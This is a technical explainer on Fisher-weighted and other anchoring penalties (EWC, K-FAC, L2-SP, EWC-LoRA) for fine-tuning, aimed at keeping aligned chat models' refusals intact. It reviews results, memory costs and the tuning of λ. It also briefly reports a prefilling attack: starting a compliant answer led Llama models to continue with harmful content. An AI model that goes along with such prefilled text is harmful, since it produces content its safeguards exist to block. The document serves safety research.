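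$$\mathbb{E}[h_i h_k\, a_j a_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[h_i h_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_j a_l], \qquad F_{\text{layer}} \approx S \otimes G, \quad S=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\; G=\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$$

The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of S by every entry of G, so two small matrices replace a very large one. The penalty on a change ΔW is ½ tr(ΔWᵀ G ΔW S), which can be computed without building the large matrix. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) uses K-FAC for language models because the full Fisher is too large to compute or store.

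The split assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are independent, which could be a poor assumption for refusals. Suppose 5% of the prompts are harmful, and a weight's input and output gradient both equal 1 on those prompts and 0 on the rest. The weight's true Fisher value is 0.05, but K-FAC gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Computing S and G separately for harmful and ordinary prompts avoids this error but doubles the storage.

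Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) reduces the error by changing coordinates. It uses the eigenvectors of S and G as new axes for the layer and measures the average squared derivative along each one. In the two-weight example, the right axes are the sum and the difference of the weights. Their Fisher values are 1.95 and 0.05, and they don't interact, so a diagonal in these coordinates is exact. In a real layer, changing coordinates removes only some of the interactions.

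Low-rank forms instead keep only a few of the most sensitive directions. In the example, keeping only the top direction gives the correct damage of 1.95 for (1, 1), but 0 instead of 0.05 for (1, −1). A weak L2-SP penalty could constrain the directions that a low-rank form ignores.

| Form | What it keeps | Numbers stored for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | All interactions within the layer | 281 trillion |
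| Diagonal | No interactions | 16.8 million |
| K-FAC | Interactions within the layer, as a product of two factors | 33.6 million |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC's axes, with a measured value for each | 50.3 million |
| Rank k | The k most sensitive directions | 16.8 million × k |

K-FAC needs more storage relative to the diagonal when a layer is far from square. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 14,336 outputs, it stores 3.8 times as many numbers. It also adds computation at every training step. For a full 4,096 × 4,096 weight change, calculating the penalty takes about as much arithmetic as running 8,192 tokens through the layer.

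### How much the extra structure helps

Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, first showed that K-FAC could substantially improve on EWC. They trained a small network on 50 shuffled versions of MNIST, one after another. With K-FAC, average accuracy stayed above 90%, almost matching a network trained on all the versions together. With the diagonal approximation, they could not find a penalty strength that balanced the first task against the latest one.

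They also trained a network on five image datasets in sequence. The final average accuracy was 83.0% with diagonal EWC and 85.3% with K-FAC. Nearly all of the gain came from the last two datasets, where accuracy rose from 79.8% to 85.8% and from 53.3% to 58.8%. On the first three, the methods differed by less than 0.2 points. K-FAC's better approximation therefore mostly made new learning easier, as expected if the diagonal had been blocking harmless weight changes.

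For language models, the closest comparison is Chen and Garner's *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). They used LoRA to fine-tune two sizes of OPT, a family of pretrained language models, and applied each penalty to the merged weight change. They measured forgetting by perplexity on text similar to the pretraining data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles.

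| Model and new task | Perplexity before fine-tuning | No penalty | Diagonal EWC | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, MNLI | 15.40 | 523.7 | 18.67 | 17.24 |
| OPT-350M, WikiText-103 | 15.40 | 31.74 | 16.87 | 16.08 |
| OPT-1.3B, MNLI | 11.18 | 23.55 | 11.72 | 11.45 |
| OPT-1.3B, WikiText-103 | 11.18 | 24.32 | 13.45 | 11.55 |

K-FAC scored at most 0.02 points below the diagonal on the new tasks and led to less forgetting in all four cases. But the diagonal alone prevented most of the forgetting. The largest gap was for the bigger model on WikiText-103, where the diagonal prevented 83% of the rise in perplexity and K-FAC prevented 97%. On another classification task, QNLI, the bigger model did equally well with either method.

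The gap was wider when they adapted a speech synthesizer to a new speaker. Its voice-similarity score for other speakers fell from 0.293 to 0.203 with plain LoRA, to 0.224 with diagonal EWC, and to 0.280 with K-FAC. The benefit of K-FAC's extra structure evidently depends on the model and the task, and neither experiment measured refusals.

K-FAC also needs more data. When Chen and Garner cut the number of examples from 20,000 to 20, perplexity for OPT-350M on MNLI stayed at about 18.6 with the diagonal but rose from 17.24 to 21.39 with K-FAC. With 200 examples, K-FAC's perplexity was 17.60, still lower than the diagonal's. A few hundred examples may therefore be enough for either method.

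The evidence for low-rank forms comes from image generation. Wang and colleagues used a rank-1 penalty, (c/2)(μᵀδ)², where μ is the average gradient and c is a scale factor. This penalty stores as many numbers as the diagonal. They trained a diffusion model on 20 groups of ImageNet classes in turn and measured image quality by FID, for which lower is better. The final average FID was 48.5 with the rank-1 penalty and 73.8 with the diagonal. In both runs, they also trained the model to match its earlier outputs on images it had generated. Without that extra training, the model forgot heavily under both penalties, and slightly more under the rank-1 penalty.

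This shortcut does not carry over directly to a Fisher estimated from a chat model's own replies, because μ is then zero apart from sampling noise. One would have to find the top eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix instead.

### Measuring curvature in aligned models

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) used curvature to repair aligned chat models after fine-tuning, instead of penalizing changes during it. They trained Llama-2 Chat, Llama-3.1 Instruct and Qwen 2.5 Instruct, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with LoRA on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions with answers written by people. They then estimated the curvature over the LoRA weights only.

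They use L-BFGS, which avoids computing second derivatives. It takes a small step s in weight space and records the resulting change y in the gradient. Since y ≈ Hs, where H is the Hessian, each pair (s, y) gives the curvature along s. They found that about ten pairs were enough, each from a batch of 64 examples. For rank-32 LoRA on the query and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, ten pairs take about half a gigabyte at 16-bit precision.

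From these pairs, L-BFGS can approximate the product of H⁻¹ and any vector. Bach and colleagues applied it to the gradient of the loss on harmful text:

$$\Delta\theta = H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}$$

Moving in this direction raises the loss on harmful text while avoiding directions in which the loss on the fine-tuning data curves steeply. This reverses the roles in EWC, which uses the curvature of the old behavior to limit new learning. Here, the curvature mainly protects the new task while the update restores the old behavior. (The pairs came from both the fine-tuning data and harmful prompts, so the separation is not complete.)

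Three rounds of repair brought refusals close to their original level:

| Model | Harmful requests answered before fine-tuning | After LoRA fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 21.4% | 0% |

The repair only slightly worsened performance on the new task. For Llama-3.1, the loss on Dolly rose from 1.2 to 1.3, compared with 1.9 before fine-tuning. The curvature information seems to matter, since the model still answered 22.0% of harmful requests after an update of similar size that combined the two gradients without it. The repair was less complete after full fine-tuning, reducing harmful answers from 42.0% to 10.5% for Llama-3.1 and from 52.0% to 22.5% for Llama-2.

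The restored refusals were also easier to bypass than the original ones. When the researchers supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the original Llama-3.1 continued with harmful content 47.4% of the time. The rate was 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after repair.

Bach and colleagues argue that repair is possible because fine-tuning shifts safety behavior without erasing it. They measured the loss on each of the 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues' test before and after fine-tuning. The two sets of losses had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.99, compared with −0.47 to 0.86 for other kinds of text. The loss surface also changed shape less on harmful text than on general text, at least along the two directions they plotted.

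However, the correlation is weak evidence that refusals have survived, because it was 0.995 for Llama-3.1 with LoRA even though the share of harmful requests answered had risen from 1.4% to 25.5%. The test consists of instructions without answers, so the loss may mostly reflect how predictable the wording of the requests is. The successful repair is better evidence, and it agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

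### Which Fisher to use with LoRA

There are three obvious ways to add EWC to LoRA, where the merged weights are again W = W⁰ + AB. One can compute Fisher values for A and B separately, precompute them for the full weights and keep them fixed, or compute them for the merged change AB and update them after each task. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, compared all three and recommended the last, which they call EWC-LoRA. Its penalty is

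$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,(AB)_{ij}^2$$

where Fᵢⱼ is now the diagonal Fisher value of the weight in row i and column j of W. The penalty depends only on the change in the merged weights, whichever A and B produce it.

Separate Fisher values for A and B are misleading because each factor's effect depends on the other. Suppose A and B are single numbers a and b, starting at 0 and 1, and the merged weight has a Fisher value of 1. By the chain rule, the Fisher value of a is b² = 1 and that of b is a² = 0. If training ends at a = 0.5 and b = 4, the merged weight has moved by 2 and the damage is 2. The separate penalty is only 0.125, because it gives the change in b zero weight and uses the Fisher value of a calculated at b = 1.

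Separate penalties can also block harmless changes. If the factors start at a = b = 1, both have a Fisher value of 1. Moving to a = 2 and b = 0.5 leaves the product and the model unchanged, but incurs a penalty of 0.625. Zheng and colleagues prove more generally that separate penalties leave out the interaction between the factors and so differ from a penalty on the merged weights.

The zero in the first example comes from LoRA's normal initialization, which sets one factor to zero, so that the model is initially unchanged, and the other to random values. The gradient for the random factor is then exactly zero, and so are its Fisher values. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by training the LoRA factors briefly before estimating the Fisher information. For an aligned model, the drawback is that this training moves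 the weights away from θ⁰ before the measurement.

Zheng and colleagues object that the precomputed Fisher includes sensitivity to the frozen weights W⁰, which adds noise. This explanation is doubtful because they also prove that the gradients with respect to W and to AB are identical, so the two Fisher matrices are equal when computed at the same weights and on the same data. The versions in their experiment differed in timing and data. They computed the precomputed Fisher once, from all the tasks the model was about to learn, and kept it fixed, but updated the merged Fisher after each task. The precomputed Fisher is misleading when it measures the wrong behavior or an outdated model.

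The main comparison used an image classifier, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. It learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, in ten tasks of ten classes each. Retention is 100% minus the average relative drop in accuracy from each task's peak. New learning is the accuracy on each task just after training, relative to a model trained on that task alone.

| Fisher estimate | Final accuracy | Retention | New learning | Extra memory |
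|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 87.6% | 98.9% | 0 GB |
| Precomputed, full weights | 83.9% | 93.2% | 94.7% | 1 GB |
| Separate, A and B | 86.4% | 94.2% | 96.5% | 4 GB |
| Merged change AB | 87.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% | 6 GB |

The merged version retained old tasks about as well as the separate one, and its higher final accuracy came mostly from learning new tasks better. This resembles Ritter and colleagues' result on the five image datasets. For someone who mainly wants to preserve refusals, separate Fisher values may therefore be less harmful than the gap in final accuracy suggests.

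Zheng and colleagues also tested EWC-LoRA on language models, using four text classification datasets in three orders. On T5-large, its average accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 75.0% for O-LoRA, a method that keeps the updates for different tasks orthogonal. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EWC-LoRA averaged 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for O-LoRA and 60.3% for TreeLoRA, another LoRA method. These modest gains show that the merged penalty works for language models, but the comparison leaves out plain LoRA and the other two Fisher estimates, and the tests measured topic and sentiment classification rather than refusals.

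### Penalties on the factors in language models

Separate penalties remain in use despite these objections. In *When the Merge Coefficient Stops Mattering* (2026), for example, the baseline called "EWC-LoRA" applies a diagonal Fisher to A and B themselves, so readers can't tell from the name alone which penalty an experiment used.

Penalizing the LoRA factors separately worked fairly well in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school math problems and measured forgetting on three tests of commonsense reasoning and science. Average accuracy on those tests was 60.9% with plain LoRA and 64.9% with a diagonal penalty on the factors. Accuracy on the math problems was 24.8% with plain LoRA and 24.0% with the penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs.

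The Fisher values were computed at the usual LoRA starting point, where the values for the randomly initialized factor are zero. The penalty therefore acts only on the factor that starts at zero. This can still work if the random factor changes little during training, because the other factor then determines most of the change to the merged weights.

Sliwa and colleagues also tried K-FAC on the LoRA factors A and B and found no improvement over the diagonal. They suggest this is partly because applying K-FAC to A and B separately reduces to a much simpler structure on the merged weights. Chen and Garner applied K-FAC to the merged change itself and did see a gain. Sliwa and colleagues may also have used too little data, since they estimated the curvature from only one or two batches per dataset and K-FAC degrades more than the diagonal when there are few examples.

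*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that Laplace-LoRA fits K-FAC to LoRA factors after fine-tuning to estimate how uncertain the model is. Despite its similar name, this method does not protect earlier behavior.

### Applying the merged penalty to an aligned checkpoint

EWC-LoRA needs two changes before it can protect an aligned model. By default, its stored Fisher starts at zero, so the first fine-tuning task has no penalty for moving away from the original model. A developer would instead start with Fisher values computed at θ⁰ on refusals and ordinary answers. The poor CIFAR-100 result for a precomputed Fisher does not apply here, because these values are computed on the behavior and at the weights the developer wants to preserve.

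EWC-LoRA also moves the anchor, as online EWC does. After each task, it merges AB into the base weights, starts a new pair of factors and multiplies the old Fisher values by 0.9. To keep the anchor at θ⁰, the developer has to penalize the total change since θ⁰, including all earlier merged updates, and not shrink the alignment Fisher values.

The storage is manageable if LoRA covers only some of the weight matrices. For the query and value matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, the merged diagonal has about 670 million entries, or 1.3 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. K-FAC also becomes much less expensive to apply with LoRA, because its penalty on a single update reduces to

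$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[(A^\top G A)(B S B^\top)\right]$$

Both matrices in parentheses are r × r, where r is the LoRA rank. At rank 16, a 4,096 × 4,096 layer needs about 1/256 of the arithmetic that K-FAC requires for a full-size change.

Sliwa and colleagues propose that developers publish curvature estimates along with model weights. For an aligned model, the developer could compute the estimates from the original safety data without releasing that data, although they recommend a privacy review first. Users could then apply the penalty without finding suitable prompts themselves.

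## Setting the strength and training with the penalty

Once a developer has the anchor θ⁰ and a Fisher value for every weight, adding EWC to a training program takes a few lines of code. At each step, the program computes the gradient gᵢ of the new loss, adds λFᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰) and gives the sum to the optimizer. Computing and adding the penalty term takes much less time than computing the gradient. Choosing the settings is harder, because a poor combination of λ, learning rate and optimizer can make training diverge or leave the penalty with almost no effect.

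### When the pull overshoots

Write dᵢ = θᵢ − θᵢ⁰ for a weight's distance from its anchor. With plain gradient descent and learning rate η, each step gives

$$d_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda F_i)\,d_i - \eta g_i$$

If ηλFᵢ is between 0 and 1, the penalty moves the weight smoothly toward its anchor. Between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots but still ends up closer than before. Above 2, every step takes it farther away. At ηλFᵢ = 3, for example, the distance doubles each time, so a distance of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps. (Any curvature in the new loss lowers the limit a little.)

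The largest Fisher value therefore limits λ for the whole model. If it is 10,000 times the typical value, each step of the penalty can close at most 0.02% of a typical weight's remaining distance to its anchor. At that rate, 1,000 steps would bring the weight only 18% of the way back.

Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018) had this problem in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, where they trained image classifiers on 50 objects in nine stages. A few weights had very high Fisher values, and EWC did not work well in its original form. Maltoni and Lomonaco averaged the Fisher values over the stages and clipped them at 0.001, which allows λ to be as high as 1/(0.001η) without overshooting. After three stages, only about one weight in 1,000 had reached this limit, so clipping left most of the weights' ranking by Fisher value unchanged.

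Another option is to divide the Fisher values by their mean, as Wiest (2026) does in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*. This makes λ easier to compare across models and Fisher estimators. It doesn't change the ratio between the largest and typical values, so clipping may still be necessary.

A closed-form step removes the stability limit from the penalty altogether. The program first takes an ordinary step on the new loss, reaching θ̃ᵢ, and then chooses the θᵢ that minimizes

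$$\frac{(\theta_i-\tilde\theta_i)^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\lambda F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_i \leftarrow \frac{\tilde\theta_i+\eta\lambda F_i\,\theta_i^0}{1+\eta\lambda F_i}$$

The result is a weighted average of θ̃ᵢ and the anchor, so it can't overshoot the anchor. The table shows how each method changes an initial distance of 1 from the anchor when the new loss has no gradient.

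| ηλFᵢ | Distance after a gradient step | Distance after a closed-form step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.25 |
| 100 | −99 | 0.01 |

Kutalev and Lapina (2022) describe a similar remedy in *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues*. They replace λFᵢ in the loss with λFᵢ/(1 + ηλFᵢ). This shrinks a weight's existing distance from its anchor by the same factor as the closed-form step, but it doesn't shrink the new movement −ηgᵢ. At ηλFᵢ = 9, the weight settles ten times as far from its anchor as it would with the closed-form step. The remedy is stable, but it protects the most important weights much less than the closed-form step does.

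Kutalev and Lapina warn about gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. Suppose the limit is 1, the new loss's gradient has length 1, and the penalty's has length 100. Clipping the sum divides both by about 100, so the model almost stops learning the new task. They therefore clip the two gradients separately before adding them.

### What Adam does to the pull

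Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by √vᵢ, where vᵢ is a running average of the squared gradient. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its pull by √vᵢ as well. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) showed in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that weights with large gradients therefore receive less regularization. They studied a pull toward zero, but the same reasoning applies to a pull toward θ⁰.

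Adam divides each weight's gradient by √vᵢ, which can cancel much of the difference in how strongly EWC pulls on different weights. vᵢ is a rough Fisher estimate, as *Continual Learning of Numerous Tasks from Long-tail Distributions* (2024) notes, and the old and new tasks probably share many sensitive weights. If vᵢ is proportional to Fᵢ, the pull on a weight is proportional to Fᵢ/√Fᵢ, or √Fᵢ. If the penalty produces most of the gradient, the cancellation is nearly complete, and Adam moves every weight toward its anchor by about η per step regardless of Fᵢ or λ.

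Suppose two weights are equally far from their anchors and one has 10,000 times the Fisher value of the other. The table shows how strongly each method pulls the important weight relative to the unimportant one.

| How the program applies the pull | EWC | L2-SP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 10,000 | 1 |
| Inside Adam, with vᵢ proportional to Fᵢ | 100 | 0.01 |
| Inside Adam, with the penalty dominating vᵢ | 1 | 1 |
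| Outside Adam | 10,000 | 1 |

Adam doesn't change the point where the new loss and the EWC penalty balance. A long enough run could still reach that point, but fine-tuning often stops well before then.

Applying the penalty separately from Adam's update avoids the rescaling. Adam takes a step on the new loss alone, and the program then applies the closed-form step with the original Fisher values. Loshchilov and Hutter introduced this separation for ordinary weight decay in AdamW, and Tian and colleagues use it for L2-SP.

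Decoupling also changes the final compromise between the new task and the anchor. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that if the optimizer divides each gradient by a fixed number sᵢ, decoupled decay is equivalent to a penalty weighted by sᵢ. For EWC, the effective importance becomes roughly √vᵢ · Fᵢ, which anchors weights more strongly when they have large gradients on the new task. This may protect refusals better, but it is no longer exactly the EWC objective.

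The useful range of λ is different too. Adam usually moves a weight by at most about η per step, so a decoupled pull of ηλFᵢdᵢ stops the drift at a distance of about 1/(λFᵢ). At η = 0.00001, a weight can move about 0.01 in 1,000 steps. If the average Fisher value is 1, λ must be around 100 or more to noticeably restrain an average weight. This estimate assumes that the code multiplies the pull by η, as in Tian and colleagues' published algorithm. Loshchilov and Hutter's version does not, so the same λ can produce a pull of very different strength.

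Kutalev and Lapina measured the effect of placement with a simpler method that has no anchor. It divides each weight's update by 1 + λFᵢ, though their main tests used another measure of importance in place of Fᵢ. They trained a small network on ten shuffled versions of MNIST and tuned λ separately for each placement. With plain gradient descent, it made no difference whether they divided the gradient or the final step. With Adam, dividing the gradient preserved much less accuracy. This is expected because dividing every gradient of a weight by the same number also divides √vᵢ by that number, so the two divisions cancel.

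Loshchilov and Hutter found that decoupled weight decay reduced Adam's test error on image classification by about 15% in relative terms and made the learning rate and decay strength easier to tune separately. But they trained networks from scratch and did not measure retention.

In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for another kind of protection. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a base model compressed to 4 bits. To protect old behavior, they removed the part of each update that would increase the loss on old examples. Applying this correction before Adam preserved 97.8% of the old answers, compared with 7.1% when they applied it afterwards and 5.4% with plain fine-tuning. Separate corrections for different types of old behavior preserved 96.7% when applied before Adam and 70.7% after.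 The main test had only 23 old questions, but further tests with 120 questions also favored correcting before Adam. Their method has no pull toward an anchor, so the result does not carry over directly to EWC, but it is a good reason to test applying the EWC penalty both before and after Adam.

Tian and colleagues' Selective Projection Decay, the variant of L2-SP that pulls back only some layers, also makes the strength easier to choose. After Adam's step, it applies

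$$\theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta-\lambda r(\tilde\theta-\theta^0), \qquad r=\frac{\max(0,\;\text{new distance}-\text{old distance})}{\text{new distance}}$$

Setting λ = 1 returns a selected layer to its previous distance from θ⁰. In the clip art experiment, accuracy on the new task stayed between 79.6% and 81.3% for λ from 0.1 to 2.1. With ordinary L2-SP, it fell to 69.7% at a strength of 0.01 and 27.3% at 0.1. With LoRA on LLaMA-7B, the method averaged 77.8% accuracy on eight commonsense tests, compared with 74.7% for AdamW. The training data came from the same eight tests, so this result, like the clip art one, measures learning of a new task.

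### A budget instead of a fixed strength

How far the model moves depends on the new loss as well as on λ. For example, if one weight starts at 0 with F = 1 and λ = 1, and the new loss is ½(θ − c)², the weight ends at c/2, which is 0.5 for c = 1 and 2 for c = 4. The damage to the old behavior is 16 times as large in the second case. To keep the weight at 0.5 when c = 4, λ would have to rise from 1 to 7.

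The constrained form of EWC sets the permitted damage directly:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{new}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2 \le \tau$$

D approximates the KL divergence from the aligned model on the prompts used to estimate the Fisher values. The budget τ is therefore easier to interpret than λ, if the Fisher values keep their original scale and the approximation is good enough. To enforce the budget, the program can update λ after each step:

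$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\;\lambda+\kappa\,(D(\theta)-\tau)\right)$$

The constant κ sets how quickly λ responds. *SAMBAR* (2026), which applies a related method to robot-control models, explains that a fixed penalty settles at a compromise, whereas an adaptive one rises until the model satisfies the constraint. With a fixed λ, the value of τ has no effect on the solution. *From Weights to Features* (2026) makes this point about limits on a language model's internal features, where a fixed penalty also keeps penalizing features that are within their budgets.

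In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) tested an adaptive penalty on the unweighted distance ‖θ − θ⁰‖, which makes it a constrained version of L2-SP. The method raises λ when the distance is more than 5% over the budget, lowers it when the distance is more than 5% under, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They were particularly concerned about the start of each task, when performance on earlier tasks can drop sharply and a fixed penalty is weakest because the weights have barely moved.

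In one experiment, an image classifier was trained with LoRA on 100 tasks of two classes each. Final accuracy was 0.7% with Adam alone and 73.1% with the adaptive penalty, compared with 79.9% when the classifier was trained on all the tasks together. Adam alone is a weak baseline, but the adaptive penalty reportedly also beat EWC and a tuned fixed pull. Varying the speed at which λ changed over a 60-fold range moved accuracy by at most 1.4 points. The pull was applied inside Adam, where an adaptive λ can make up for an overall loss of strength but can't restore differences between individual weights.

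A developer applying this method to an aligned model would change two details. First, the method moves the anchor after each task, as in online EWC, so the total drift could reach the sum of all the budgets. Keeping the anchor at θ⁰ makes one budget cover every later stage. Second, the method calibrates the budget on the first task, whereas a developer protecting refusals would choose it by measuring refusals at several values of τ.

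Wiest also starts from a constraint, that the loss on each old example must stay the same, but returns to a fixed λ without a budget. A small weight change δ changes the loss on an example with gradient g by about gᵀδ. Squaring this and averaging over the examples gives EWC with the full empirical Fisher. The derivation doesn't require θ⁰ to be a minimum, but examples that the model already fits well still count for little.

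He corrects this by dividing each example's contribution by the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the model's outputs, plus a small constant. A firm refusal can then count about as much as an uncertain answer. The correction raised final accuracy by 2.0 points on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects. In a language test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the score was 56.9% with the correction and 57.0% without it.

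### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, so a copy of 7 billion anchor weights takes 14 GB. The Fisher values take another 14 GB in 16 bits or 28 GB in 32 bits. Full fine-tuning with Adam already requires about 112 GB for the weights, their gradients, a 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages. EWC adds 28 to 42 GB, and L2-SP adds 14 GB. Kutalev and Lapina's method saves the 14 GB for the anchor, but it doesn't pull the weights back toward their starting values, so they can drift without limit over a long training run.

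Fisher values are often tiny, so the number format matters. If the gradient for one example has length 1, a typical derivative across 7 billion weights is about 0.000012, and its square is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. This value becomes zero in fp16, a common 16-bit format whose smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Most weights could then lose their protection without any error message. The bfloat16 format has nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, and its relative rounding error is at most about 0.4%. That is accurate enough for storing the Fisher values but not for summing them. If only fp16 is available, the program can multiply the Fisher values by a large constant and divide λ by the same constant.

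The weights also need to be stored with enough precision for small updates to take effect. For a weight near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update smaller than about 0.00006 is lost to rounding. A weak pull from the penalty may never change such a weight unless the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy.

LoRA saves most of the extra memory. The frozen weights already serve as the anchor, and the Fisher values only have to cover the matrices that LoRA changes. These figures are for Llama-2-7B:

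| Stored item | Full fine-tuning | LoRA on query and value matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Separate anchor | 14 GB | 0 GB |
| Fisher values, 16-bit | 14 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Fisher values, 32-bit | 28 GB | 4.3 GB |

Computing the Fisher values can take more memory than storing them. On an image model, Zheng and colleagues measured about 24 GB of memory use for EWC-LoRA and 18 GB for plain LoRA. The model has about 86 million weights, so storing its Fisher values accounts for little of the difference. Training time was nearly the same, at 10 minutes 31 seconds per task for EWC-LoRA and 10 minutes 22 seconds for plain LoRA.

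### Choosing λ and reporting the whole curve

There is no reliable default for λ. *Continual Learning with Fully Probabilistic Models* (2021) reports a suggestion to set it to 1/η, but the rule's effect depends on the scale of the Fisher values. Even after Wiest rescaled them to average 1, the best λ for EWC was 1 on ImageNet-R and 0.0003 in the language test. Zheng and colleagues tested values from 10 to 10¹⁰ and were able to use 10⁷ for all their image datasets. Kutalev and Lapina found that the best strength hardly depended on the number of tasks, so a search on a short sequence may be enough if later tasks are similar.

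The search also has to cover a wide enough range of strengths. On ImageNet-R, all of Wiest's EWC variants did best at λ = 1, the highest value he tried, so a stronger penalty might have worked better. In the language test, the tuned EWC penalty scored 57.0%, the same as plain fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues also found no benefit from an EWC penalty on LoRA factors, where average accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 77.3% for plain fine-tuning. A penalty that changes nothing may be too weak, and only a wider search can rule this out.

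Choosing λ on the test data can exaggerate a penalty's benefit. In Wiest's exploratory language experiments, he chose settings using the same scores he reported, and one of his variants scored 62.7% while EWC scored 59.7%. When he chose λ on separate validation data, the same variant scored 56.5% and EWC scored 57.0%. He had also replaced one of the three tasks, so the selection method may not explain the whole reversal.

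A single average can hide the trade-off as well. In Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, two other LoRA methods had similar final accuracies of 86.3% and 86.8%. The first retained more of the old tasks (94.8% against 91.9%), while the second learned the new ones better (98.2% against 95.8%). For an aligned chat model, a sensible procedure is:

1. Tune plain fine-tuning first, including the learning rate and the number of steps. Save several checkpoints along the way.
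2. Compute the Fisher values, rescale them to average 1, and clip the largest. Record the estimator, the original mean, the clipping limit and whether the pull acts inside or outside Adam.
3. Train with λ = 0 and with values spaced by factors of 10. Extend the range until the weakest penalty matches plain fine-tuning and the strongest almost prevents new learning. Then add values spaced by factors of about 3 where the results change fastest.
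4. For each λ, measure new-task performance, attack success rate, over-refusal and general ability on validation data. Repeat the most important runs with different random seeds.
5. Test intermediate checkpoints too. One of Ma and colleagues' methods finished with 97.8% of the old answers intact but had only 29.9% after 16 of its 128 steps, so stopping early would have given a much worse model.
6. Plot attack success rate and over-refusal against new-task performance for every λ. Draw the same curves for L2-SP and for plain fine-tuning at different stopping times, and compare the methods where their new-task performance is equal.
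7. Choose λ from the validation results, then run the final test once on prompts that played no part in the choice. Publish the full curves along with the chosen setting, so that someone who needs fewer harmful answers or better new-task performance can choose a different λ.

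## Equal or Fisher-weighted: what direct comparisons show

EWC needs more data and memory than L2-SP, so it is worth using only if it preserves more of the old behavior at the same performance on the new task. It did so easily in the two-weight example with exact Fisher values. Few experiments compare the two penalties on real networks, and most of those use classifiers. Their results differ on how much the weighting adds.

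### One new task for a pretrained image classifier

Li and colleagues tested both penalties in the paper that named L2-SP, where they call the EWC penalty L2-SP-Fisher. They took networks trained on ImageNet or on Places 365, a large collection of scene photographs, and fine-tuned them on indoor scenes (MIT Indoors), dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) and everyday objects (Caltech 256, with 30 or 60 training images per class). They chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation. To measure forgetting, they put the original output layer back and tested the network on its original task, where accuracy before fine-tuning was 54.7% for Places 365 and 76.7% for ImageNet.

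| New task | New-task accuracy: weight decay | L2-SP | Fisher-weighted | Old-task drop in points: weight decay | L2-SP | Fisher-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors | 79.6% | 84.2% | 84.0% | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Stanford Dogs | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images | 81.5% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images | 85.3% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

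The equal and Fisher-weighted penalties perform almost equally on the new tasks. On the old tasks, networks trained with either penalty lose far less performance than those trained with weight decay, and 95–98% of that improvement comes from moving the anchor from zero to the starting weights. Fisher weighting adds only 0.4 to 0.6 points. These percentages may somewhat overstate the anchor's contribution, because weight decay itself pulls the network away from its starting weights and the table doesn't include fine-tuning without a penalty.

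The Fisher-weighted penalty has a small advantage on all four datasets. The advantage is clearest on Stanford Dogs, where new-task accuracy is equal and the old-task drop is 0.5 points smaller. With 60 images per class on Caltech 256, Fisher weighting reduces the old-task drop by 0.4 points but lowers new-task accuracy by 0.4, a trade that a slightly stronger L2-SP penalty might also achieve. Li and colleagues don't report how much the old-task drops varied between runs, so differences this small could be noise.

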